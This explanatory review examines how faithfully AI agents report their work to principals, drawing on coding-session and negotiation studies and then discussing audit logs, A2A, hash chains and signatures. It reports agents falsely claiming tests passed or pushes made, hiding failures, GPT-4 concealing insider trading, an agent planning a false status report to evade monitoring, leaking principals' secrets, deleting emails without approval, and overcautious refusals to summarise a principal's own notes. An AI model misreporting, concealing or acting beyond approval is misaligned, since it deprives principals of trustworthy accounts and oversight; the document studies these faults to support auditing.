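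Both figures sound worse than they are, largely because they reflect how short the reports were. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. A report with four claims about 59 actions therefore scores at least 0.93 on omission, however good the claims are. A sentence such as "I updated all 39 files" gets credit for a single edit. F1 has a similar limit. If the model lists four actions for that session and all four are right, F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, close to the actual median of 0.14.

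### Does it matter if routine actions are missing?

Principals often don't need to know every action an agent took. A developer who asked for a bug fix has no use for a list of every file the agent opened. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's measure of omission gives the same weight to opening a file as to deleting a folder. If a log holds 50 actions, a report that mentions only the one deletion that mattered has an omission score of 0.98. A report that lists ten trivial edits and leaves out the deletion looks better, with a score of 0.80.

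The researchers counted 1,148 commands in the log that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. These make up about one in 310 actions, and nearly any developer would want to hear about them. The study does not give the share of these commands that appeared in the reports. That share would be more useful to a principal than the 9.4%.

Routine actions are also sometimes the only evidence for a claim. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass", but it had never run a test. Its log contained twelve actions, all of them either file reads or text searches through the test files. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, when it had only listed them. A third said it had created pull request 117, a formal proposal to merge new code, but it had only looked at some automated checks and read a few files.

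The tests in the first session might have passed if run, so the claim is an extrinsic rather than intrinsic hallucination. But a developer who reads it probably won't run the tests. About a third of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted were, like this one, about an outcome ("the bug is fixed"), which a reader can't confirm by finding one matching action.

A negotiation has fewer routine steps than a coding session. Any of the 40 messages between the buyer's agent and the supplier's could have added, changed or withdrawn a term. A report could omit most greetings and superseded offers, but leaving out nine messages in ten would be riskier than in a report on a coding session.

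Readers can't rely on a thin report as a warning that something went wrong. The study's abstract states that neither omission nor recoverability depended on whether the session later needed human correction, but the results show a small difference in omission. When a developer later changed or removed lines that the agent had written, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval about 0.6 to 2.5 points), which is unlikely to be chance. In practice the abstract is close to right about omission, because no reader could tell a report that leaves out 91% of the actions from one that leaves out 92%. The researchers report no such test for recoverability, but they found that it was unrelated to how far the agent had strayed from its plan.

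### Reports that follow the abandoned plan

Before they start, many agents write down what they intend to do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used these plans to ask whether a report describes the work or the intention. They turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types, then measured how much of the report's sequence also occurs, in the same order, in each of the other two. If LCS(*R*, *X*) is the length of the longest sequence of steps that the report *R* and another record *X* have in common, allowing for gaps, and |*R*| is the number of steps in the report, then:

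*C*(*R*, *X*) = LCS(*R*, *X*) / |*R*|

Repair index = *C*(*R*, plan) − *C*(*R*, log)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It then reads, edits, reads again and edits again, but never runs the tests. If it reports that it read, edited and ran the tests, all three reported steps are in the plan but only two are in the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. If it reports that it read, edited and edited again, only two of the steps are in the plan but all three are in the log, so the index is 2/3 − 1, or about −0.33. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

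Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was exactly zero and 39% of values were positive, so reports do not generally repeat the plan. But the index rose steeply as the work departed from the plan. Departure is scored from 0, where every planned step occurs in the log in order, to 1, where none does, and a move from 0 to 1 was associated with a rise of 0.77 in the index. Reports matched the log when agents stuck to their plans, but tended to resemble the plan when agents had abandoned it.

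Part of that relationship follows from the formula. If the log contains every planned step in the planned order, it also contains any sequence of steps that the report shares with the plan, so the index can't be positive. Low values are therefore expected for agents that followed their plans. The sessions in which the agent left its plan are more informative, because the index could have been positive or negative. Its median in those sessions was positive.

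The measure is also coarse. It distinguishes only six types of action, so a report of one edit can match a different edit in the log, and with about four claims per report, the index can take only a few values. The plans came partly from a language model that extracted them from the agents' prose, with a reasonable F1 of 0.81 on 50 hand-checked passages. A report can also resemble the plan without containing a false statement. Still, the tendency is uncomfortable for a principal, because a buyer's agent that planned to collect three quotes but stopped after one might write a report that reads as though it had compared the market.

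### An AI adjudicator that sided with the agents

A developer can't tell from omissions how many of the claims in a report are wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure that too, but the attempt failed. Where a claim named a file or a command, they used simple rules to search the log for it. A language model judged most of the others, about 53% of all claims. By this method, 35.3% of all claims had no support in the log.

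The researchers then took 99 of the claims that the model had decided and judged them by hand without seeing its verdicts:

| | Adjudicator found support | Adjudicator found none |
|---|---|---|
| Human found support | 29 | 7 |
| Human found none | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 claims, or 56%. They would have agreed on about 45% by chance, given how often each of them found support. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455), or 0.185. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

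The adjudicator's errors mostly favoured the agent. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims for which the human found no support, and rejected only 7 of the 36 that the human accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore regard the 35.3% as a minimum and draw no conclusions from it. The human's own figure, 63 unsupported claims out of 99, isn't a fair estimate for reports in general either, because the sample contained only claims that the rules had been unable to settle. The study therefore doesn't establish what share of a coding agent's claims is false. Its figure for omission is still usable, because an adjudicator that credits agents too readily makes omission look smaller than it is.

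This result also matters for the negotiation experiments, where an AI judge did the counting. Pan and colleagues checked their judge, and it did well, but three of the four candidates they tried would have been poor choices. An error rate from an AI judge is hard to trust without such a check.

### Claims of success

An agent's claim to have finished a task is easier to score than its whole report. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 tasks, which involve operating a computer through its screen. When the stronger agent claimed to have finished, it was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the weaker one. The weaker agent admitted failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did, even when it had failed. A company therefore can't assume that a new agent's claims are as reliable as those of the agent it used before, and a more capable agent may be less likely to admit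 failure.

Ordinary obstacles seem to be enough to make agents report falsely. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes tests of 11 agents on simple reading, writing and search tasks in which something prevented the agent from doing the job properly. All 11 hid failures or claimed work they had not done. Those models are now old. More recently, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes where an agent acted against the developer's wishes. That percentage doesn't show how many of the sessions had an inaccurate report.

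The same paper quotes Anthropic's admission that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A subagent is an agent that has been given part of another agent's task. Exchanges between AI agents create more opportunities for this, because a principal's agent may also relay the counterparty's claims without verifying them.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete its task and still misdescribe what it observed or what a file contains. The parts buyer's agent really had closed a deal at $41, but that doesn't show that the rest of its report was accurate.

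### How often is there something to disclose?

The remaining evidence comes from Liu's test, *Faithful Delegates?*, in which "faithful" means keeping to a mandate rather than reporting accurately. To achieve "faithful success", the test's main score, an agent must reach an agreement within the principal's limits if one is possible and walk away if none is. It must also never break a limit, skip a required approval or reveal something confidential. The score doesn't cover what the agent tells its principal, so an agent could misstate an offer to its principal and still achieve a faithful success.

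Seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, achieved faithful success in 6% to 75% of episodes, depending on the model. A simple rule-based program reached 92%, though Liu wrote it knowing how the test was made. Of the models' 13,755 agreements, 48% involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. That share ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst.

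That 48% measures misconduct during the negotiation, not false reporting, because the test doesn't include a report on the finished deal. Much of the misconduct is revealing information the agent should have kept private. All but one of the models revealed the principal's limit more often than they broke it. They revealed it in 2% to 80% of episodes and agreed to deals beyond it in 1% to 26%. The agent in the supplier example would count toward the 48% because it told the supplier about the $45 ceiling.

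The figure is still a useful estimate of how often a summary would have something important to disclose. If an agent reported only the price, about half of these agreements would reach the principal with a breach left unmentioned. The price would often give no hint of one, since 29% of the agreements with a breach were still better for the principal than its limit. In one episode, the counterparty's message contained what looked like an automated compliance check. Gemma-4-12B, a small model from Google, replied with the principal's passport number and home address, which a summary of the financial terms would not reveal.

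When the principal had tightened its limit partway through a negotiation, 13% of the agreements that followed met only the old limit. An agent still working from the old instructions could mistakenly report such a deal as within its mandate.

Liu's one measure of reporting is how often the agent asked its principal to approve an amount that the counterparty had not offered. This happened in 0% to 27% of episodes, depending on the model. The highest rate was for gpt-oss-20b, which also had unusual trouble producing replies in the required format, and no other model exceeded 7%. The agent may have misstated an offer or wanted approval for a counter-proposal of its own. The count includes both, so Liu treats it as a sign of possible trouble and not as a breach.

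These rates may not carry over to agents that people actually use. The principals and their secrets were invented, the counterparty followed a script, and the test included no human negotiators and none of the leading commercial models. Nobody has checked the software that detects disclosures by hand. It also doesn't score paraphrases, so it missed any limit that an agent revealed in other words.

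### The missing test

A brief search of research preprints found no study of negotiations between two AI agents that checks the summary each agent gives its principal afterward against the transcript, though one may exist elsewhere. Such a study would not be hard to run, since Liu's test and the one by Pan and colleagues already record every offer and acceptance, and a researcher could ask each agent for a summary at the end.

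A test of whether a report is complete has to start from the commitments in the transcript. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) contains a questionnaire for people who review summaries of customer-service conversations. One question is whether the summary correctly interprets the service agent's promise to the customer. Promises are the right thing to ask about, but reviewers can answer "not applicable" when a summary mentions no promise. A summary that left out a promise would therefore not be marked down on this question, and neither would the buyer's one-sentence report.

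Such a test could find more or less misreporting than the 13% that Pan and colleagues found. It might find less because the terms are settled by the end of a negotiation, so the agent no longer has to track a changing offer. The agent also has no consent to obtain, and misconduct towards users fell by two thirds when Pan and colleagues removed that step. It might find more because a final summary has to compress the whole exchange into a few lines. The user who lost the ball found out because the software showed the real terms next to the agent's request, but a principal who receives only a summary has nothing to compare it with.

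## Why do reports depart from what happened?

A buyer may learn in September about a repeat order that its agent never mentioned. The agent may have misunderstood the supplier, lost track of the term, or received an incomplete account from another agent. It may also have written the kind of report its training rewarded, believed something the supplier's agent told it, or hidden the order on purpose. Researchers have measured loss of detail fairly thoroughly, but the claim that training leads to inaccurate reports still rests mostly on inference.

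### The agents never settled on one deal

Two agents can both write "agreed" with different terms in mind, so their summaries may conflict even if both report sincerely. People guard against this by repeating a date back or asking what the other person meant, a process linguists call grounding.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) examines failures of grounding in 720 games between pairs of language models. The agents shared a limited stock of resources, such as wood and stone, and each had private projects that needed a particular mix of them. In each of four rounds, each agent could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders for any resource exceeded the supply, neither earned anything.

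The agents ordered too much in 15.7% of rounds. An AI judge found that they had agreed on a workable split and then abandoned it in 17.1% of all rounds, and in 41.7% of the rounds with excess orders. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, then worked out its order without referring to the proposal. At other times, it noticed a more profitable order after its partner had accepted, and placed that instead. By these figures, about three in five abandoned agreements did not lead to excess orders, so a principal who saw only that the round had paid out would not have known about them.

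When Yao and colleagues showed one pair of models the full details of each other's projects, the share of rounds in which they misunderstood each other fell from 37.5% to 1.0%, but the share with an abandoned agreement fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. An accurate report of what two agents agreed may therefore be a poor guide to what they do next. For example, a buyer's agent could correctly report an agreed order for 500 units while the supplier's agent enters 400 in its own system.

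The judge agreed only moderately with human annotators, with a kappa of about 0.4 or higher for all but one label. The models were also fairly small or are now old, and they had no principals to report to. The games are decent evidence that agents lose track of their agreements. The inference that this makes their reports wrong is reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### Details drop out of the agent's context

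A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task approaches the limit, the surrounding software usually has a model summarise the history, deletes the original from the context and lets the agent continue from the summary, a process called compaction. When the agent later reports to its principal, it works from that summary instead of the full history.

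*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes how the process repeats. Leaving aside the fixed instructions and the latest interaction, which stay in full, each new summary *M* depends on the previous one and on the history *H* since then:

*M*ₜ = *C*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *H*ₜ)

Here *C* is the compaction step. The agent has no other record of *H*ₜ in its context afterwards, so if *M*ₜ omits the July cancellation date, *M*ₜ₊₁ can't restore it. The agent can't easily notice the gap either. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors can't be detected from the compacted text alone.

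According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), exact numbers and exceptions to general rules are among the first things compression discards. The rebate and the right to cancel are such details. Summaries also lost rules in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), in which Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues had agents build software under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints to be kept. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

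Salle and colleagues suspect that models keep the information they need to continue a task and drop information that they need only to do it correctly. Their sample of 44 real coding sessions fits this explanation, since the summaries lost 6% of users' requirements for the product, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. If they are right, a negotiating agent's summary is more likely to lose a cancellation clause settled 20 messages ago than the current price, because the agent needs the price to make its next offer but can keep bargaining without the clause.

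Overall, the summaries in those sessions kept 81% of the users' constraints. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 17% survived, but it used mostly open models and usually placed one instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material. In one of the paper's tests, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction.

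Compaction can also add false information. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared small open models' summaries with a ledger of the agents' permissions. One summary recorded that a colleague had conditionally approved a change, when he had withdrawn his approval. In one set of tests, false permissions of this kind appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. These rates are probably underestimates, because the AI readers that confirmed the errors saw only summaries that a simple filter had flagged. An agent that continued from such a summary could tell its principal, in good faith, that it had permission.

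The evidence is strongest for compaction, but compaction may not affect a short deal. Forty messages of 150 words come to roughly 8,000 tokens, and Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens or more. The buyer's agent probably had the whole negotiation in its context when it wrote the report, unless it had also read several catalogues or bargained with a dozen other suppliers in the same session.

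### Each handoff can lose something

A company may split a purchase among four agents. One bargains, another checks the terms, a third coordinates the work and a fourth writes to the principal. Suppose each agent independently has a 0.9 chance of passing on any commitment it receives. A commitment then gets through all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The supplier's deal had four commitments, so the chance that all of them reach the principal is 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19.

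| Chance that each agent passes a commitment on | One commitment gets through four agents | All four commitments get through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 19% |
| 95% | 81% | 44% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 92% |

The table's top row, which assumes that 90% of facts survive each handoff, is pessimistic for a modern agent that has room to restate everything. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026), models passed on a brief of 12 facts six times, with instructions to restate all of it. A strong model still had at least 97.3% of the facts at the end, or about 99.5% per handoff. A very small model kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the format, or about 92% to 97% per handoff.

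The assumption of equal losses is also doubtful. In the strong model's worst format, nearly all the loss came when the model first wrote the brief in that format, and later agents copied the result almost perfectly. They would presumably have copied an error just as accurately. When Zeng planted a wrong name in the small model's messages, the name survived the next three handoffs in 83% to 100% of cases.

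Losses are larger when the messages must be short and the agents are still working out what matters. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) built 56 text games with hidden rules and compared one agent that played eight times with a chain of eight agents that each played once and left a 300-character note for the next. The notes lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from a full history.

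Agents that received the complete record did as well as the single player, so handing over to a new agent did no harm in itself. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could read the full record of every earlier game, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Under the simple model above, one summary written from the transcript keeps a commitment with probability 0.9, compared with 0.66 after four rounds of summarising.

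Telling the agents to keep a structured ledger barely helped in these games, although ledgers worked well when Wei and colleagues tested promises in a team chat. This is probably because Yibo Liu's agents had to discover the rules, and an agent can't record a rule it hasn't understood. Commitments are usually explicit in a transcript, so a ledger should be more useful in a negotiation.

An agent may also know something important and fail to communicate it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all the agents shared favoured the worse option, but facts that only individual agents knew should have led the group to choose the better one. In 400 episodes with each of Anthropic's models, groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the other models' groups did so 17% to 36% of the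 time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

If a majority means at least three of the four votes, coin tosses would have given the better option a majority in 31% of episodes, so most of these discussions were about as useful as chance. Human groups have the same weakness, in which someone who alone knows a fact never mentions it, or drops it once the others seem to agree. Anthropic's agents were making decisions, not writing reports, but a procurement team of agents could fail in the same way. If three of them had compared prices and only one had read the clause about September, the coordinator might hear a lot about price and little about the clause.

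### Training can favour the reassuring report

Developers train language models partly by rewarding answers that people or AI graders rate highly. A grader who reads only the report can't tell whether it is accurate, so training reinforces whatever looks good. As a result, reports can become too favourable even if the model has no intention to deceive.

A small invented example shows when this happens. An agent has failed at its task. If it admits this, the grader gives it *h* points. If it claims success, it gets 1 point when the grader doesn't check and loses *c* points when the grader does. The grader checks with probability *q*, so a false claim earns (1 − *q*) − *qc* on average. The false claim earns more than the admission whenever

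*q* < (1 − *h*) / (1 + *c*)

With *h* = 0.2 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 0.4, so a grader who checks three reports in ten would teach the agent to claim success. The developer could fix this by checking more often, giving more credit for an honest admission, or giving a larger penalty for a false claim.

There is suggestive evidence that real training works this way. Chu relays a report in which OpenAI describes compaction summaries, written during training, that contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says that better grading lowered the rate in later runs. That is consistent with grading having been part of the problem, although other things may have changed between the runs. The figures are OpenAI's own and cover models in training, not the reports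 that customers receive.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, say that training on human feedback causes a related fault, the tendency to defer to whoever is speaking. They give limited evidence for this. If they are right, the same tendency could lead an agent to give way to the counterparty during the negotiation, then tell the principal what the principal would like to hear.

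*CURA* found that the stronger of two agents never admitted failure, which also fits this account. But an agent that can't tell it has failed would produce the same result, whatever its training rewarded.

### The counterparty's words end up in the report

An agent reads the counterparty's messages in the same context as its principal's instructions, and it may not keep track of who said what. Its summary can then present the counterparty's claim as a fact, or even as a permission, without anyone attacking the agent. Chu traced 42 false permissions in agents' summaries and found that half of them followed a remark by someone who had no authority to approve anything. Most of the others followed an approval that somebody had since withdrawn.

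Agents also vary in how well they notice when a source is lying. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

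A negotiating agent is often in a worse position, because the counterparty may be its only source on some points. If the supplier's agent says that steel costs have risen, no other source will contradict it.

Making agents more guarded can also lead them to withhold information from their own principals. Li and Shi tested 13 models in conversations where a counterparty probed or pressured the agent. Three of the models failed more than half the time, mostly by refusing legitimate requests. In one type of failure they list, the agent refuses to summarise its principal's own notes for the principal because it treats them as confidential. Li and Shi did not score the accuracy of agents' reports, but an agent that behaves this way could leave its principal with no report.

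### Concealment

In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares in a simulation. GPT-4 acted on an insider tip and hid this from its manager.

Newer models have also misled others in tests, and sometimes their private reasoning shows that they meant to. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting orders to rewrite the same program in different languages, without telling them about each other. One agent, running on Opus 4.6, planned to have its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript in an automated status check so that a rival agent's monitoring software would leave it alone. The target was another agent rather than a principal, but the plan involved a false status report, and the agent wrote down why it wanted to send it.

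The summaries that OpenAI flagged are closer to the reports a principal reads, since they included instructions for the agent's next session to hide failures. They also show that concealment and training can both explain the same report, because rewards can teach an agent to conceal, and the agent may then do it knowingly.

These examples show that models can conceal things on purpose, but not how often an agent does so in an ordinary purchase, where it has less reason to.

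### Why the reader often can't tell

If an agent agrees to a repeat order but reports only "Agreed 500 units at $41", the buyer can't tell from the report whether the agent lost track of the repeat order or hid it. Suppose that 2% of such omissions are deliberate. If careless and deceptive agents write identical reports, the probability that this omission is deliberate is still 2% after the buyer reads the report. A follow-up question may not help either. An agent that has lost track of the repeat order will sincerely say there were no other orders, and one that is hiding it will say the same.

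In Pan and colleagues' game with the hats and the ball, the agent made two false statements. Only its private reasoning, which the user could not see, showed that the first was a mistake and the second a cover-up.

A large number of reports provides more evidence about why errors occur. Careless errors should sometimes make the agent look worse than it was, so a buyer might become suspicious if every error is flattering. Even then, the agent may not have intended to deceive, since compaction drops some kinds of detail more than others and training can tilt reports towards good news.

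The cause matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another. If the agents misunderstood each other, they need to confirm a single list of terms before they close the deal. If an honest agent left out the July date because its context no longer contained it, suspicion won't help, but the agent can rewrite the report from the full transcript. An agent that wants to hide the repeat order can leave it out even when it has the transcript, so the buyer would need a record that the agent can't alter and someone else to read it.

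Asking the agent for a second report, written from the transcript, is still an easy first step. If the repeat order now appears, the buyer has learned about it in time to cancel, but doesn't know why the first report left it out. The agent may have recovered a lost detail, or it may have realised that someone was checking.

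## What can an audit log prove?

An audit log that holds all 40 messages between the buyer's agent and the supplier's can show whether the agents agreed on a repeat order, even if the report left that out. A well-protected log can prove what one agent sent to another and that nobody has edited the record since, but it usually can't prove that nothing else happened.

### What to record

A transcript alone doesn't show everything the buyer may want to know, such as what limit the agent was working under or whether anyone approved the final terms. A useful log therefore includes tool calls as well as messages. Tool calls are requests the agent makes to other software, such as a price database.

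| What the log records | In the supplier deal | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Each message, with sender, recipient and time | The supplier's agent proposes a repeat order in message 28 | Who introduced the term, and when |
| Tool calls and their results | The agent searches a catalogue and finds a rival's price | Whether the agent really compared prices |
| The model and instructions in force | The model's version and the full text it was working from | Whether a changed model or prompt explains an error |
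| The mandate | A ceiling of $45 a unit | Whether the agent stayed within its authority |
| Approvals | A manager's consent, with the time | Whether anyone agreed to the second order |
| The version of the terms accepted | Version 4, with the cancellation date of 17 July | Which deal the agents closed |

The approval entry should include the text that the manager saw. If she clicked "approve" under the one-sentence report, she consented to 500 units, and an entry that reads only "approved" would not show that. The entry for instructions should include any summary that replaced the agent's context during compaction. If the July date was missing from that summary, the buyer would have good evidence that the agent left it out by accident, and if it was still there, the buyer could at least rule out compaction as the cause.

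### Who writes the log

An agent that writes its own log can omit the same things from the log that it omits from its report. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes how other parties, such as deployers and tool providers, could keep the record instead. The deployer, the company that runs the agent and offers it to users, can see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent. The provider of a tool the agent uses sees only the requests it receives. If the deployer's log contains one order but the supplier's ordering system received two, someone should investigate the discrepancy.

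The paper also argues for agent identifiers, labels attached to an agent's messages or requests. An identifier may show only that some AI agent was involved, or it may identify a particular agent and come with an "agent card" that describes its model, permissions and the people responsible for it. Without an identifier, a log may show that "agent 7" agreed to a repeat order but not whose agent that was.

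The deployer isn't a neutral record keeper either. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects that agent logs generally come from the party whose activity they describe. A faulty or compromised agent can omit, alter or invent entries, and its operator has no independent way to notice. Figuera proposes that the service receiving an agent's request write the record instead.

Developers have since built versions of these ideas. Agent cards are now part of a widely supported standard for communication between agents. Researchers have also built recorders that seal an agent's log against later changes, though most are prototypes. *NovaFabric* (2026), for instance, packages a whole session's record with a signature and a trusted timestamp.

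### What the Agent2Agent protocol records

Google published Agent2Agent (A2A), the standard with agent cards, in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together. Version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support the protocol, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

In A2A, a client agent sends requests to a server agent. They usually organise the work as a task, which has an ID, a status, a history of messages and a set of results called artifacts. The history resembles a log, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* doesn't guarantee that it is complete. The server agent decides which messages to keep, and may drop passing remarks and anything written before the task began. Clients must not rely on finding a message in the history unless the two sides have arranged it separately. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* has operations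 for sending messages, but none for retrieving or listing them on their own.

If the buyer's agent is the client and the supplier's agent is the server, the supplier chooses which messages appear in the protocol's history. To avoid relying on its counterparty's records, the buyer needs its own software to save each message as it is sent or received.

A2A also leaves most of the other log entries to the companies that use it:

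| Log entry | What A2A 1.0 provides | What implementers must add |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Whether the client or the server sent the message | The identity behind it |
| Time | An optional time for each change of status | The time of each message |
| Tool calls, model and instructions | Nothing, because agents can keep these private | A separate log on each side |
| Mandate | No dedicated field | The limits in force |
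| Approvals | A status for tasks that are waiting for authorisation | Who approved what |
| Accepted terms | Artifacts, which can hold a final document | Version numbers and a rule for acceptance |

*Enterprise Implementation of A2A* explains that identity comes from the login details on the web connection, not from the message itself. A company that saves only the messages will therefore have no record of identity. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends detailed logs on both sides but does not require them, so two companies could follow the protocol correctly and have no usable record of their deal a month later. Ghumare also warns that tasks are stored in the computer's memory by default, so a restart erases them.

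A company can sign its agent card, and the signature shows that nobody has altered the card since, but not that the company is the one the buyer had in mind. In one known attack, someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address where clients send requests. A buyer deceived this way could have an accurate and complete log of its negotiation with an impostor.

These gaps are understandable, since A2A is mainly a way to delegate work. Under the specification, agents should deliver results as artifacts and not rely on messages to carry critical information. Negotiating agents could do the same by putting the agreed terms, with a version number, into an artifact that both sides save. Each message also has an optional field for extra data, which could hold the time and a signature.

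### How a hash chain exposes changes

Even if the buyer's software has saved every message, someone with access to the file could change "17 July" to "17 August". A hash function can make such edits detectable. It turns any text into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

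A separate hash for each message would expose an edited message, but not necessarily a deleted one. A hash chain solves this by including the previous entry's hash in each new one. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks and records agents' actions from outside the computer they run on, the hash of entry *i* is:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the content of the entry. If someone edits message 28, its hash no longer matches the one included in message 29. A checking program recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports where it first breaks and whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong link or an altered entry.

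The chain doesn't protect against someone who controls the whole file. They can edit message 28 and then recompute hashes 28 to 40, which takes only 13 calculations, and the new chain passes every check. They could also delete the last five messages, which would leave a shorter but valid chain.

An outside party therefore has to hold a copy of the latest hash. If the buyer sends *h*₄₀ to an auditor when the deal closes, a rewritten log will end in a different hash, and the auditor will notice without needing to see the messages. A timestamping service can also do this by signing the hash together with the time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that without such a party, anyone relying on the log still has to trust its operator.

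The outside copy protects only the entries that existed when the operator sent it. If the operator sends its latest hash every hour, a dishonest employee has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries. Pactum's fastest negotiation took 87 seconds, so an entire deal could begin, end and be rewritten in the log before the next copy went out. Sending a hash at the close of every deal would be safer.

### How to prove one message out of 100,000

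A chain is inconvenient when a company wants to prove that one old message is in a large log. The checker has to work through every later entry to reach the hash that the auditor holds. A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. With four messages:

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)

root = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

The auditor keeps only the root. To prove that message 3 is in the log, the buyer supplies the message and an inclusion proof, which consists of the two hashes *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The checker hashes the message to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂, and compares the result with the auditor's root.

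Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so for a log of *n* messages, the proof needs about log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. For 100,000 messages that is 17, since 100,000 is between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072). At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up 544 bytes. For the supplier deal, which has 40 messages, the proof needs at most six hashes.

Merkle-tree logs are well tested. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, covers billions of certificates with them, as *Right to History* (2026) notes. Such logs also support consistency proofs, which show that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. These proofs guard against an operator that keeps one version for the buyer and another for the supplier, but only if the buyer and supplier compare root hashes or an independent witness does it for them.

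### What signatures from both sides add

Hashes can show that a log hasn't changed, but not who wrote the messages in it. For example, a buyer's software could invent a generous offer from a supplier, add it to the log and send the resulting hash to the auditor, and every check would succeed.

A digital signature ties a message to its sender. The sender creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the supplier's agent signs its offers, the buyer can't forge one and the supplier can't easily deny making one. The buyer's agent should sign its messages too, so that the supplier can prove what the buyer's agent accepted. Each signature needs to cover the hash of the preceding messages as well as the new text. Otherwise, someone could attach a signed "agreed" to a different offer.

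Anyone who steals an agent's private key can sign anything as that agent. Even if the buyer's agent did sign, its signature doesn't show that the buyer authorised the deal.

Signed messages don't prove delivery either. If the buyer's agent sends a cancellation on 16 July, the supplier could claim that it never arrived. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that receives a request signs a receipt recording what it observed. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it to a public Merkle log that independent witnesses also sign. The owner can collect the receipts from the log without trusting the agent or its operator.

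In a negotiation, though, the receiver is the counterparty, which has its own interests. The supplier would readily issue a receipt for the buyer's acceptance of the repeat order, because the receipt helps it collect $20,500, but it has less reason to confirm a cancellation. The buyer could treat a cancellation as unfinished until the receipt arrives, and call the supplier if 17 July is close.

### An intact log can still be incomplete

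*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that none of this can prove that a log is complete. Suppose the buyer's agent held a second conversation with the supplier's agent over an unrecorded channel. The log, including all its hashes and signatures, would be identical if that conversation had never taken place, so no test of the log can distinguish the two cases.

Misconduct is therefore much easier to prove than good conduct. One signed message revealing the $45 ceiling, plus a full record of the agent's permissions, is enough to show a breach. To show no breach occurred, the buyer needs independent records that would have captured one.

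The same paper cites an experiment that compared a log kept by the agent's harness, the software that runs the agent, with a log kept outside it. The experimenters introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. As expected, a hash chain over the harness's own log detected none of them, because it protects a false entry just as well as a true one. The outside log exposed all 28. That result is encouraging, but the sample is small enough that an outside log could still miss as many as one case in ten.

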